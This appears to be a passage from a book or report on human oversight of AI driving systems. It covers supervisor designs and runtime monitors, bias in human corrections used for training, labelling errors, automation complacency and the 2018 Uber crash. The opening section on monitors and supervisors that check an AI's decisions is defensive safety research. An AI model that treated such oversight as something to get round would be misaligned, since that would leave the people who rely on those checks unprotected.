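TEACHING's researchers also worked on how to keep a system safe when its AI makes a mistake. In *Dependable Integration Concepts for Human-Centric AI-based Systems*, Macher, Akarmazyan and colleagues (2021) point out that traditional safety methods rely on predictable functions, which always give the same output for the same input. A trained network that no longer changes is often predictable, but engineers can't check every input it might receive, and a network that keeps learning may later respond differently to the same input. The paper describes four designs for dealing with these problems.

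| Design | What the AI does | Where the safety comes from | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a person approves | Analyses the situation and recommends an action | A person decides whether and how to follow the advice | The system can't operate by itself |
| B: pre-checked policies | Picks from a fixed set of policies | Engineers check the policies and the switches between them in advance | The AI can do only what the set allows |
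| C: deterministic supervisor | Proposes actions freely | A predictable model works out its own answer and checks the AI's | Engineers must build two systems of nearly equal sophistication and run them in step |
| D: AI as monitor | Watches a conventional system for abnormal behaviour | The conventional system works without the AI | The AI must learn what is normal and must never make the system less reliable |

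TEACHING's driving demonstration resembles design B, with the three driving profiles as the fixed set. Macher and colleagues argue that in this design a wrong choice by the AI can't make the system unsafe, so the AI is not a safety-critical component. This is true only if every profile is safe wherever the AI might choose it. If the aggressive profile is safe on a dry motorway but dangerous on an icy street, the choice between profiles affects safety. Neither paper describing the demonstrations reports checking the profiles for this.

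The paper makes the same claim for design C, which it proposes for fully driverless cars. The runtime monitor on the X-62A is a related design, and it works well partly because a minimum altitude is easy to define and measure. Safe city driving is harder to define and measure. A simple supervisor will miss some hazards or reject good driving, while a sophisticated one will be harder to verify. The supervisor may also miss the driving system's mistakes if both depend on the same sensor, such as a camera that can't detect a pedestrian in the dark.

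Design D suits a developer who already has a dependable conventional system, such as an autopilot, and wants earlier warning of faults. TEACHING's "cyber-blackbox" for aircraft is close to this design. The AI can do little direct harm if it only raises alarms, but Macher and colleagues also allow it to trigger countermeasures automatically. A false alarm could then disturb a normal flight, which makes it much harder to meet the requirement that the AI never reduce reliability.

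Only design A relies on a person for safety while the system is running. In the other three, people can still teach the AI with feedback, but engineered safeguards protect against its mistakes. Macher and colleagues call the person in design A a "safe" decision gate and write that the AI's potentially wrong decisions "are monitored by the human". The design therefore depends on the person catching the AI's errors, an assumption that experiments on supervisors' trust have tested.

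To reject bad advice, a person has to know what good advice would look like. A missed hazard is harder to catch because the AI recommends nothing, which leaves the person nothing to reject. The paper lists freeing people from analysis to do other work as a benefit, but someone who has stopped analysing the situation has less to check the AI against.

Driver assistance is a more demanding version of design A, because the car acts unless the driver intervenes. Xing and Brown each had to intervene at a railway crossing, and only Xing did so in time.

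## How accurate is the feedback people give?

Random mistakes in feedback largely cancel out, which helps explain why Bewley's simulated jet could learn despite them. But real people's mistakes are often biased in one direction. For example, a supervisor needs time to notice a danger and react, so corrections tend to come late. Collecting more late corrections makes the developer's estimate of when to act more precise, but the estimate is still late.

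### Late corrections

Suppose a supervisor takes over 1.5 seconds after the car should have started braking for a pedestrian. At ten frames a second, the recording contains 15 frames of bad driving before the takeover, and plain copying treats all of them as correct. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 21 metres in that time.

The error affects more frames when a policy plans ahead. In the production cars described earlier, the training target for each frame is the car's path over the next six seconds, so every frame in the last 7.5 seconds before the takeover has a target that includes some of the late stretch. That is about 75 frames instead of 15. Ren and colleagues treat targets as suspect only in the last six seconds, so a path that starts seven seconds before the takeover still counts as good driving, even though it includes half a second of the late stretch.

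Their main fix, starting the recorded correction up to 2.5 seconds sooner, assumes that the person reacted within that time and that the same manoeuvre would have worked earlier. A method called RLIF avoids estimating the delay. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan, 2025) describes how RLIF gives the action just before a takeover a reward of −1, and reinforcement learning then lowers the value of the actions that led to it. If all other rewards are 0 and γ is 0.99, an action 1.5 seconds earlier that always leads to a takeover has a value of about −0.86. An action that avoids the takeover keeps a value of 0, so the policy shifts towards it.

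This works only if the policy has tried the better action in that situation, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but dangerous on a street. It also depends on the supervisor noticing mistakes, because a missed mistake gets a reward of 0, the same as good driving.

### Takeovers that the software didn't need

Drivers may also take over when the software's plan is reasonable. As evidence, Ren and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pnina Gershon and colleagues at MIT, which looked at people driving with Super Cruise, Cadillac's hands-free driver assistance. *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (Dalgaard, 2021) reported that people used the system on real roads differently than many researchers would expect.

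Sometimes the car ends the automation itself. In month-long trials with 14 drivers, Super Cruise initiated 265 disengagements in 5,514 miles, or about one every 21 miles. A log that doesn't record whether the car or the driver ended the automation will mix these events with drivers' objections. The newer *ADAS-TO* recordings separate them.

Needless takeovers can also teach a car to request help when it doesn't need it. Xue and colleagues examined a network trained to predict when people would take over in a driving simulator. At one point in a drive, it predicted a high probability of a takeover even though the car was safe. The researchers thought this was probably because people had been too cautious near hazards.

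Developers can filter out needless takeovers, but a filter makes mistakes too. In a hypothetical example, 6,000 of 10,000 takeovers are needless, and a filter removes 80% of those while keeping 90% of the justified ones. The developer is left with 4,800 takeovers, a quarter of them still needless, and has lost 400 records of real faults. Replaying each takeover in a simulator, as the bus developers did, depends on the simulator reproducing whatever worried the driver. Asking the driver for a reason, as Brown's Tesla did, depends on the driver knowing the reason and taking the trouble to give it.

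### Corrections from people who aren't in control

Kelly and colleagues argued that DAgger gets poor examples because the car may not be responding to the person who is steering. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) measured how much this matters in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, using a robot arm that had to push one of four objects at least 10 cm away from the others.

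Ten students each trained two policies for a robot arm, both starting from 20 demonstrations in which the student moved the arm with a game controller. For one policy, the student then gave 40 more demonstrations. For the other, the student watched 40 of the robot's own attempts at half speed and used a mouse to mark what the arm should have done. The policies trained with extra demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained with mouse corrections.

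The researchers also asked five of the students to move the arm through the task again and then reproduce their own commands with the mouse. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it. Squaring these figures shows that the mouse commands accounted for about 36% of the variation in rotation and only 5% of the variation in extension. The students had slow replay and an on-screen guide to the size of each command, much like the pilots who taught the drone to fly through trees, so these aids aren't enough to make feedback accurate.

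Poor labels may not explain the whole gap between 60% and 40%, because the robot's failed attempts also put the arm in awkward positions, which gave the second policy more complicated recoveries to learn. In one simulation, such recoveries made the labelling method fail even with a faultless teacher, because the robot strayed into an area where it needed different steering and its policy was too simple to learn both kinds. In another simulation, set on a grid, labelling the robot's own attempts worked at least as well as demonstration when the teacher was faultless. It also worked when the teacher's labels were replaced at random 30% of the time, although learning took more data. The students' errors therefore probably explain part of the gap, but the study doesn't show how much.

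Giving the person real control, as HG-DAgger does, is the best way to get more accurate feedback when it is safe. The person must be able to recognise the danger and act before the car hits something. An office worker who draws the path a car should have taken has no control of the car, and probably makes errors like those of Laskey's students.

### Asking for judgements instead of steering

Xue and colleagues took a different approach because they reasoned that people are better at comparing two stretches of driving than at driving perfectly. In their method, AGSA, the software decides when to hand over control. The person indicates whether help was really needed, drives for a short fixed period, and then indicates whether that stretch was better than their previous one. A network uses these answers to learn when a handover helps most in the long run.

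As in RLIF, the driving policy gets a reward of −1 for the action just before a handover and 0 for its other actions. It never copies the person's steering, so a clumsy driver can rescue the car without teaching it to drive badly.

The researchers tested the method in MetaDrive with students who knew little or nothing about the simulator. They added random control delays and sudden speed changes so that people would make mistakes. Each method in the table was trained for 20,000 steps. EnsembleDAgger requests help when the policy's uncertainty is high, while under RLIF and Proxy Value Propagation people decide when to step in. The safety cost counts collisions and departures from the road.

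| Method | Steps that needed a person | Safety cost in training | Successful test drives | Safety cost per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | 17,300 | 55 | 0% | 8.38 |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 20,000 | 64 | 17% | 6.05 |
| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 19% | 3.90 |
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 40% | 5.78 |

AGSA roughly doubled the success rate while requiring much less attention from participants, who also found it less stressful. However, its test drives had more safety violations than RLIF's. This may be partly because its cars got further and so had more chances to hit something, but a policy that fails 60% of the time and has nearly six violations per drive is far from safe.

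Proxy Value Propagation scored much higher in the comparison by Li and colleagues, where it completed 80% of test drives, also in MetaDrive. That version was trained for 50,000 steps, so the difference can't all be due to delayed controls and inexperienced teachers. Still, success rates obtained with attentive people and responsive controls may be a poor guide to what ordinary drivers could teach a car.

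AGSA assumes that people's broad judgements are accurate even when their driving isn't. The researchers also tested it on simulated walking robots, but those tests couldn't check this assumption because the judgements came from the simulator's own scores. They do show how much the method relies on it, since removing the comparisons between stretches of control cut one robot's average score from 118 to 36.

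In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) also let the software request help, based on an estimate of how far the policy has strayed from what the expert would do. They report a 40% improvement in takeover cost and learning efficiency over an older method based on uncertainty. Their method relies on the estimate remaining accurate in situations the expert has never dealt with.

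### What people do and what they prefer

A person's driving may not show how they want to be driven. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a simulated 9.6-mile route. In a later session, they rode as passengers in four simulated cars. One copied the student's own driving, one copied another participant's, one was aggressive and one was defensive. The researchers changed the scenery and the look of the other cars so that students wouldn't recognise their own driving.

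The students tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did. They also tended to believe that the style they preferred was their own, but the style they thought was theirs correlated little with their actual style. A car that faithfully copied its owner's driving could therefore disappoint the owner, who might not recognise the driving as their own.

The experiment is weak evidence about the size of this effect because its fifteen students watched a projection screen and felt no braking or cornering. But the effect is consistent with a survey in Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, in which most people wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving. Those who already trusted the technology expected a car that drove much as they did.

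A takeover can be hard to interpret because people may not drive the way they want to be driven. A supervisor may object to a narrow gap as a passenger, then leave an equally narrow one while driving. The decision to take over reflects what the supervisor wants from the car, but a policy that copies the steering that follows learns the supervisor's own driving habits.

The usual fix is to have people rate rides as passengers, which assumes that they can judge safety as well as comfort. But many dangers, such as a car hidden behind a lorry, cause no discomfort until it is too late.

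### Missing and misplaced objects

Errors in sensor labels cause problems at an earlier stage, because a car can't give way to a motorcycle that its software has not learned to detect. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, checked driving data labelled by leading commercial firms. They found errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a public Lyft dataset. When they examined every object in one 15-second scene from their own organisation, they found 24 that the annotators had missed. Elsewhere, both the annotators and an internal audit had missed a motorcycle that passed close to the car and was visible for less than a second.

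The researchers built a program called Fixy to find missing labels by comparing the human labels with the output of an object detector. Fixy learns the usual sizes and speeds of objects from existing labels. If the detector finds something with a steady, plausible size and speed where people labelled nothing, Fixy puts it near the top of a list for an expert to check. It found 18 of the 24 missing objects. If both the annotator and the detector missed a pedestrian, Fixy would miss the pedestrian too.

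A newer audit shows how much the error rate depends on what counts as an object. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues relabelled KITTI, a widely used set of street images, and the number of objects rose 60%, from 39,597 to 63,348. Many of the added objects were small, partly hidden or in areas that the original annotators had deliberately ignored. When the count included only larger objects that annotators mostly agreed on, the missing objects came to 2.4% of the original total. A further 5.5% had badly placed boxes and 1.2% had the wrong class. Relabelling Cityscapes, another set of street images, added only about 5% to the number of objects.

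Smaller checks of KITTI fit this pattern. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) corrected 97 images and increased the number of boxes from 566 to 955, mostly by labeling distant or partly hidden cars. *AutoVDC* (2025), an automated checker, helped its developers find 39 plainly wrong labels in the KITTI test set, such as a van marked as a car.

Automatic checks are less effective on real errors than on the artificial ones that researchers often use to test them. Penquitt and colleagues tried three specialised tools, and all did worse than sorting unmatched detections by the detector's confidence. That simple method found only 44% of the errors in Cityscapes, and 72% of the items it flagged were not errors.

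Some labels are wrong because of the labelling procedure. A laser scanner takes about a tenth of a second to sweep the scene, during which a car at motorway speed moves three metres. If an annotator fits a box to points from the wrong part of the sweep, the box ends up ahead of or behind the car. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) reports boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 metres in the three datasets studied. The researchers examined ten sequences from each dataset and chose the fastest-moving ones from one of them, so typical errors are smaller.

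They repaired the boxes by calculating a physically possible path for each vehicle and moving its boxes onto it. The corrected boxes contained between 18% and 30% more of the laser points, after adjustment for the vehicle's motion. The repair assumes vehicles turn and accelerate at a nearly constant rate between frames, which is reasonable for most traffic but less so for a car that swerves.

### When people disagree

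Penquitt and colleagues had at least 11 people judge each object and recorded their disagreement in the label. If eight people choose "cyclist" and three choose "pedestrian", the label becomes 73% cyclist and 27% pedestrian. A network trained on such labels can learn that some objects are hard to identify. This assumes the disagreement comes from unclear images rather than careless work.

It also assumes that the opinions are independent. Annotators who saw a suggested answer chose it more often than those who saw none, by 6.1 percentage points in Cityscapes and by 16.8 points for kitchen objects in a collection of everyday images. There was no such effect in KITTI. The researchers measured this bias against a small set of labels made without suggestions, then applied an existing correction method, which reduced the bias in Cityscapes only to 5.5 points.

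Disagreement about driving is harder to represent. Suppose raters choose a quick merge over a slow one 60% of the time. The preference formula given earlier then gives the quick merge a higher score, with β times the difference in scores equal to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The result is the same whether every rater is slightly unsure or two groups hold firm, opposite views. Always merging quickly would bother hardly anyone in the first case, but in the second it would annoy 40% of passengers on every trip. A developer can fix this by fitting separate scores for each person or group, if each has supplied enough ratings.

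### Reading danger from the body

TEACHING's stress sensor responds to sweat, and a passenger may sweat because of a near miss, a sharp bend or an unwelcome phone call. In their 2022 demonstration, De Caro and colleagues also measured heart rate and tracked 68 points on the person's face, but the stress estimate used only the skin reading. They didn't test whether the readings differ between danger and discomfort.

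Even a good stress detector would raise mostly false alarms about danger, because danger is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one minute in 1,000 is dangerous, and that passengers show stress in 90% of dangerous minutes and 5% of safe ones. Then only about one in 57 stressful minutes would be dangerous. A developer who treated every stress reading as a sign of danger would mostly train the car to avoid things that are unpleasant but safe.

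Combining the stress reading with data about the car and its surroundings should help. Stress just as the gap to the vehicle ahead closes is more likely to mean danger than stress on an empty road. But this assumes the car's sensors have detected the hazard. A passenger's alarm would be most valuable when the car has missed the hazard, and then the added data would make the alarm look false.

### Too few examples of the rarest dangers

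Even accurate feedback can lack examples of the rare hazards where it matters most. Most of the takeovers in Ren's recordings concerned navigation or lane changes, and the researchers left extremely rare cases to future work. If a hazard causes one in 10,000 takeovers, their 11,162 usable takeovers would contain about one example on average, with a 33% chance of none.

A simple fix is to give rare examples more weight. Training normally adds up the error on every example, so a weight of 100 makes one recording count as much as 100 ordinary ones. This assumes the recording shows the right response, so if the supervisor braked 1.5 seconds late, the extra weight also reinforces the delay. Xue and colleagues mention a method, CEILING, that sets the weights using people's ratings of the behaviour, which helps only if the raters recognise the late braking.

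Simulated versions of a rare case provide more variety than repeated copies, but this approach relies on the simulator changing the right things. Software that requests help could also collect more rare examples. However, Xue and colleagues found that a policy can become less uncertain after a few visits to a dangerous situation, even if it still hasn't learned what to do there.

*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) combines people's corrections with a reward written by engineers, and allows for errors in both. Jiang and colleagues report that the reward can make up for several kinds of faulty correction. This is promising for rare dangers because an engineer can penalise hitting a train without waiting for anyone to record a collision. But it works only if the reward and the corrections fail in different situations.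 If the reward penalises only collisions, a car that drives past flashing lights at a level crossing when no train is coming gets no penalty, and a driver who is looking at a phone won't correct it either.

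## Why do supervisors come to trust automation too much?

Drivers are more likely to look at a phone when they think the car doesn't need them. In *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed 604 regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot. Users of all three said they were more likely to do something other than driving when the system was on. A common explanation is automation complacency, where people check automation less because they have come to expect it to work. A complacent supervisor doesn't correct faults on the road, and the developer gets no record of them.

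### How reliable automation weakens its supervisor

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave a person to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring, because even a motivated person can't keep watching a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. They also get worse at taking over, because skills fade without use. This matters because the situation is usually difficult when the automation fails, so the person needs more skill than usual despite being out of practice.

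Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later experiments in 2010 and found that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for the person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. Practice alone doesn't prevent it. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, drew on the same research in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. It cited evidence of complacency among air traffic controllers, in aviation crashes and in the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at noticing failures when a system fails less often.

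Some supervisors choose to do something else instead of watching, but others stop paying attention without realising it. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that minds tend to wander when driving is monotonous, as it often is for someone supervising automation.

Checking a reliable system less often is also partly sensible, since nobody can look everywhere at once. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure proves complacency only if the person checked less often than an ideal observer would have. This is a fair reason not to blame a plant operator with 50 dials to watch, but a weaker one for a driver, because a pedestrian can step out at any moment and the road ahead is the main thing to watch.

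### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Drivers can watch the road and still fail to intervene because they expect the car to deal with what is there. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, all employed by Volvo Cars, studied 106 drivers on a test track. The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes behind another vehicle, which then moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a rubbish bag.

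Victor and colleagues told drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. The researchers concluded that these drivers saw the obstacle but didn't understand that they had to act.

With 76 drivers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%. Drivers on a test track may also assume that the organisers won't let them come to harm. But even 19% would be a serious problem for driver assistance, which depends on drivers who are watching the road to brake when necessary.

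Trust can develop quickly on public roads too. In *Do you trust me?*, a hidden experimenter in the back seat steered a car that participants believed was automated. After a couple of hours, most participants didn't intervene when the car swerved to avoid a sudden hazard. The researchers took this as a sign of trust, although they hadn't asked about trust in a questionnaire. Not intervening may have been the right decision, because the car was already avoiding the hazard. The danger is that drivers might also not intervene when a car fails to avoid one.

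### What happens over weeks of use

Month-long trials give a better idea of how owners behave. After a month with Pilot Assist, Volvo's driver assistance system, people were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. Once used to the system, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. These figures come from *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund.

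*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) followed up that work by comparing three groups over four weeks. According to Electronics360, the 29 volunteers drove a 2017 Volvo S90. Some became more distracted as they got used to the system, while others were distracted from the start. In one group, drivers were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the automation, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. All three groups were more distracted with the automation than without it. The roads may explain part of that difference, because people who use the system mainly on quiet motorways would probably be more distracted there anyway.

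In a separate trial, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car gave 3,858 attention warnings in just over 12,000 miles, about one every three miles, according to EVMagz's *Study Reveals Increased Driver Distraction in Vehicles with Partial Automation*. Most drivers responded within three seconds. Many had learned when the reminders would come, and IIHS president David Harkey said in the IIHS announcement that people will nudge the wheel every few seconds if the car trains them to. A developer therefore shouldn't treat a nudge as evidence that the driver has been checking the car's behaviour.

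New users of driver assistance may pay more attention than they do when driving manually. AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior* describes an experiment in which people's mental workload was higher with driver assistance than without it. After six to eight weeks with the car, they paid less attention to driving, at least on undemanding roads. A short test with new users could therefore make supervision look safer than it will be two months later.

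### The 2025 and 2026 experiments

*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of repeated use from the effect of seeing the automation fail. In the study, 45 people each made five 25-minute drives through a simulated city, a day or two apart. For 22 people, the automation worked perfectly until near the end of the last drive. The other 23 met five situations per drive that the automation couldn't handle, such as certain left turns, and got a four-second warning each time.

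A camera tracked everyone's eyes and triggered a warning if they looked away for more than five seconds at a stretch or ten seconds out of 30. These limits came from a United Nations regulation and a European safety-rating protocol. People in both groups looked away about 20% of the time, and that share hardly changed between drives. But their trust rose, and their individual glances away seemed to get longer.

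In the last drive, the automation failed without warning. It did not slow down for a 10 km/h speed limit sign and kept driving towards a construction barrier 50 metres beyond it. At 30 km/h, a driver had nearly six seconds between the sign and the barrier. Two of the 22 people in the first group and one of the 23 in the second hit the barrier. Including these three, eight people in the first group and four in the second came within 1.5 seconds of a collision.

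The group that had experienced the system's limits reacted sooner. A randomly chosen person from this group would react faster than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 67% of the time, with a plausible range of 51% to 84%. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that experiencing limits keeps trust at a more suitable level. But this group already trusted the automation less before its first drive, and the researchers ran the two groups months apart instead of assigning people at random. Experiencing the limits may well have helped, but some of the difference could have been there from the start.

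The crashes are more worrying than their small number suggests, because the researchers thought that people probably expected something unusual in the final session, whereas an owner on the way home from work has no reason to. On the other hand, people may have been less careful because nobody can get hurt in a simulator.

A bad failure seems to lower trust only briefly. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) studied 40 people in a simulated car with Level 3 automation, which let them watch videos on a tablet. During one drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell immediately but later recovered fully, and people monitored the car more closely only until the swerving ended. That could be reasonable if the cause of the swerving had gone away, but the drivers had no way of knowing whether it had.

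### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at 45 mph with one operator behind the wheel. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path.

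The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in such cases, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take over. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

The operator's phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. NTSB investigators found from the cabin video that she had looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

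The operator was not tired, and Uber had given her three weeks of training, which used motorised dummies to prepare operators for pedestrians crossing unexpectedly. She had completed the same route 73 times with the automation on. On the previous lap that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same stretch of road, and nothing had happened.

Supervisors are unlikely to discover a rare danger over a few dozen trips. If a car makes a deadly mistake on one trip in 1,000, a supervisor has a 93% chance of completing 73 trips without encountering one. Those trips would feel almost the same as trips in a car that never makes such a mistake.

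Uber had also removed several protections. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had to both watch the road and mark unusual events on a tablet. Managers rarely checked the cabin videos, although the checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. The car's original emergency braking system was off while Uber's software drove, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that braking system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

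The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, disputes this ranking. He argues that so many routine trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that the term "automation complacency" implies that the fault lies in the supervisor's mind. The cases of the 18 other operators support his view, because they suggest that the job itself produced this behaviour. Still, streaming a programme for a whole trip is more deliberate than letting one's mind wander.

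### A stopped car and a slow aeroplane

Driver-assistance crashes often involve a similar mistake. The NTSB listed overreliance on automation among the causes of crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in January 2018. One night in February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda stopped in a motorway lane in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was using BlueCruise, a hands-free system that checks the driver's eyes with a camera.

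NHTSA reported in January 2025 that the Ford system's cruise control didn't respond to stationary objects at 62 mph or above, a restriction meant to reduce false detections. A driver who has felt the car slow behind moving traffic hundreds of times could easily expect it to stop for a stationary car too. As in Victor's experiment, reliable behaviour in one situation gives people a false idea of what the system will do in another.

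Pilots can trust automation too much even when it is working as designed. In July 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, were approaching San Francisco too high. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that mode, pulling the levers back stopped the automatic throttle from controlling speed, although it stayed switched on.

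The pilot thought the throttle would maintain the target speed of 137 knots. Instead, the speed fell to about 103 knots, and the aircraft struck a sea wall short of the runway. None of the three pilots in the cockpit corrected the falling speed in time. Three of the 307 people on board died. Investigators advised the airline to let its pilots fly by hand more often, to counter the loss of skill that Bainbridge had described 30 years earlier.

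### How missed faults damage the training data

As an invented example, suppose a fleet's software makes 100 errors that require a takeover in every 10,000 km. An attentive supervisor catches 90 of them, and a complacent one catches 60.

| | Attentive supervisor | Complacent supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Faults needing a takeover | 100 | 100 |
| Faults caught, which appear as takeovers | 90 | 60 |
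| Faults missed, which look like normal driving | 10 | 40 |
| Takeovers per 1,000 km | 9 | 6 |
| Faults the developer infers by assuming that supervisors catch 90% | 100 | 67 |

The takeover rate falls by a third even though the software is no better, and the number of uncorrected faults rises from 10 to 40.

How much this harms the next version depends on how the developer uses the data. Suppose the right response to each fault is to move the car one metre to the left, and the software doesn't move it. A network that learns by minimising squared error will learn the average of the recorded responses. It learns to move the car 0.9 metres from the attentive supervisor's data, but only 0.6 metres from the complacent supervisor's, which may not be enough to clear a cyclist.

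RLIF, which penalises the action just before a takeover, is somewhat less affected. The average penalty for the faulty action falls from 0.9 to 0.6, but training still discourages the action. Proxy Value Propagation is affected more because it treats driving without a takeover as acceptable, so the 40 missed faults count as approval.

Supervisors are also most likely to relax where the software has usually done well, so they are likely to miss a larger share of the faults there. If they catch only 30% of the faults at a junction that looks easy, most of the recordings of those faults will show the wrong action, and a policy trained to copy them will become more likely to repeat the fault.

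The production cars that Ren and colleagues studied save recordings only around takeovers. When a driver misses a fault, the car usually doesn't record it, unless the driver takes over within the next half minute or has just done so. This keeps most false approvals out of the training set, but the developer doesn't learn about the fault.

Uber's test car let operators give more detailed feedback. They could mark an unusual action by the software and, after a takeover, choose an icon to show whether the situation had been hazardous. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system disengaged by itself and the operator marked the event. She marked nothing after that. Without the cabin video, the record of those minutes would look the same as if she had watched the road and found nothing wrong.

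A developer could use such video to discard any apparent approval given while the supervisor was looking away. This is worth doing, but it wouldn't exclude Victor's drivers, who were looking straight at the obstacle and still didn't act.

Repeated updates can make the problem worse. Each update tends to fix the kinds of faults that supervisors catch, so the kinds they miss make up a larger share of the faults that remain.

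### Cameras, crews and training

Eye-tracking cameras are the most direct response to inattention. They can stop long distractions, but the limits in Nkusi's study are generous. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 70 metres in five seconds. The Uber operator's last look away from the road lasted about five seconds, so a warning based on that glance alone would have come too late or not at all. Over the whole trip, she looked away for an average of about ten seconds in every 30, right at the study's second limit. A camera applying that limit would probably have warned her several times before the crash, which might have changed her behaviour.

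Nkusi and colleagues suggest also counting glances longer than about one second and adjusting the warnings to how the driver behaved earlier in the trip. This would make it harder for drivers to learn the timing of the reminders, as the Tesla drivers had. It would not help a driver who is watching the road but expects the car to brake.

After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a manager when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also cut the maximum time at the wheel from ten hours to four, with a compulsory break after two. Shorter shifts should reduce fatigue, but the operator in the crash had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence that she was tired. The drivers who crashed in Victor's study did so after half an hour. A limit short enough to prevent complacency would be hard to use in a test programme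 and impossible to impose on car owners.

Uber also went back to two-person crews. The second person can notice hazards, handle the tablet and discourage the driver from using a phone. The NTSB said that the second operator and the new camera began to address the failures in oversight, but it had no crash data to show how well they worked. Several people can still share the same wrong assumption, as the Asiana crew did.

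A second person also lets the developer estimate how many faults both people missed, with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose the driver notes 60 faults and the passenger independently notes 70, with 42 on both lists. The driver caught 42 of the passenger's 70 faults, or 60%. If the driver caught the same share of all faults, there were about 100. Together they found 88, so both missed about 12. The estimate will be too low if both people relax in the same places, but it is still better than assuming that a falling takeover rate means better software.

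There is less evidence for training. The AAA Foundation's *Driving with partial driving automation systems* found interactive in-car lessons a promising way to engage drivers in formal instruction. People in the focus groups said they had learned mainly by trial and error. But drivers who engage with a lesson may still supervise poorly months later, and Victor's drivers crashed despite explicit instructions. Letting people experience the system's limits looks more promising than describing them, if the difference between Nkusi's groups holds up in a randomised trial.

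Victor and colleagues recommend changing the design instead, so that automation either does not rely on the driver at all or makes it unmistakable that the driver is in charge and the system only assists. Keeping the driver in charge would give up some of the convenience that people buy driver assistance for.

### Explaining what the car is responding to

Explanations are meant to correct the driver's expectations directly. In September 2026, researchers from MIT and Motional published a study in *Nature* of a method called the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how they inserted it into the middle of a car's planning network. CW-Net turns the network's internal calculations into concepts such as "close to cyclist" and shows them to the driver. The last part of the planning network must then use those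 concepts to choose the car's path.

This last step matters because an explanation can sound convincing and still have nothing to do with the real cause. Feng (2026) warns in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that plausible wording can change people's confidence without making them more competent. In CW-Net, the concepts on the display help determine what the car does. Tomov (2026), one of the study's authors at Motional, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples and that it changed driving performance by less than 1%.

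The researchers tested the display in a real autonomous car with a safety driver. The car once kept stopping near a traffic cone. The driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that didn't exist.

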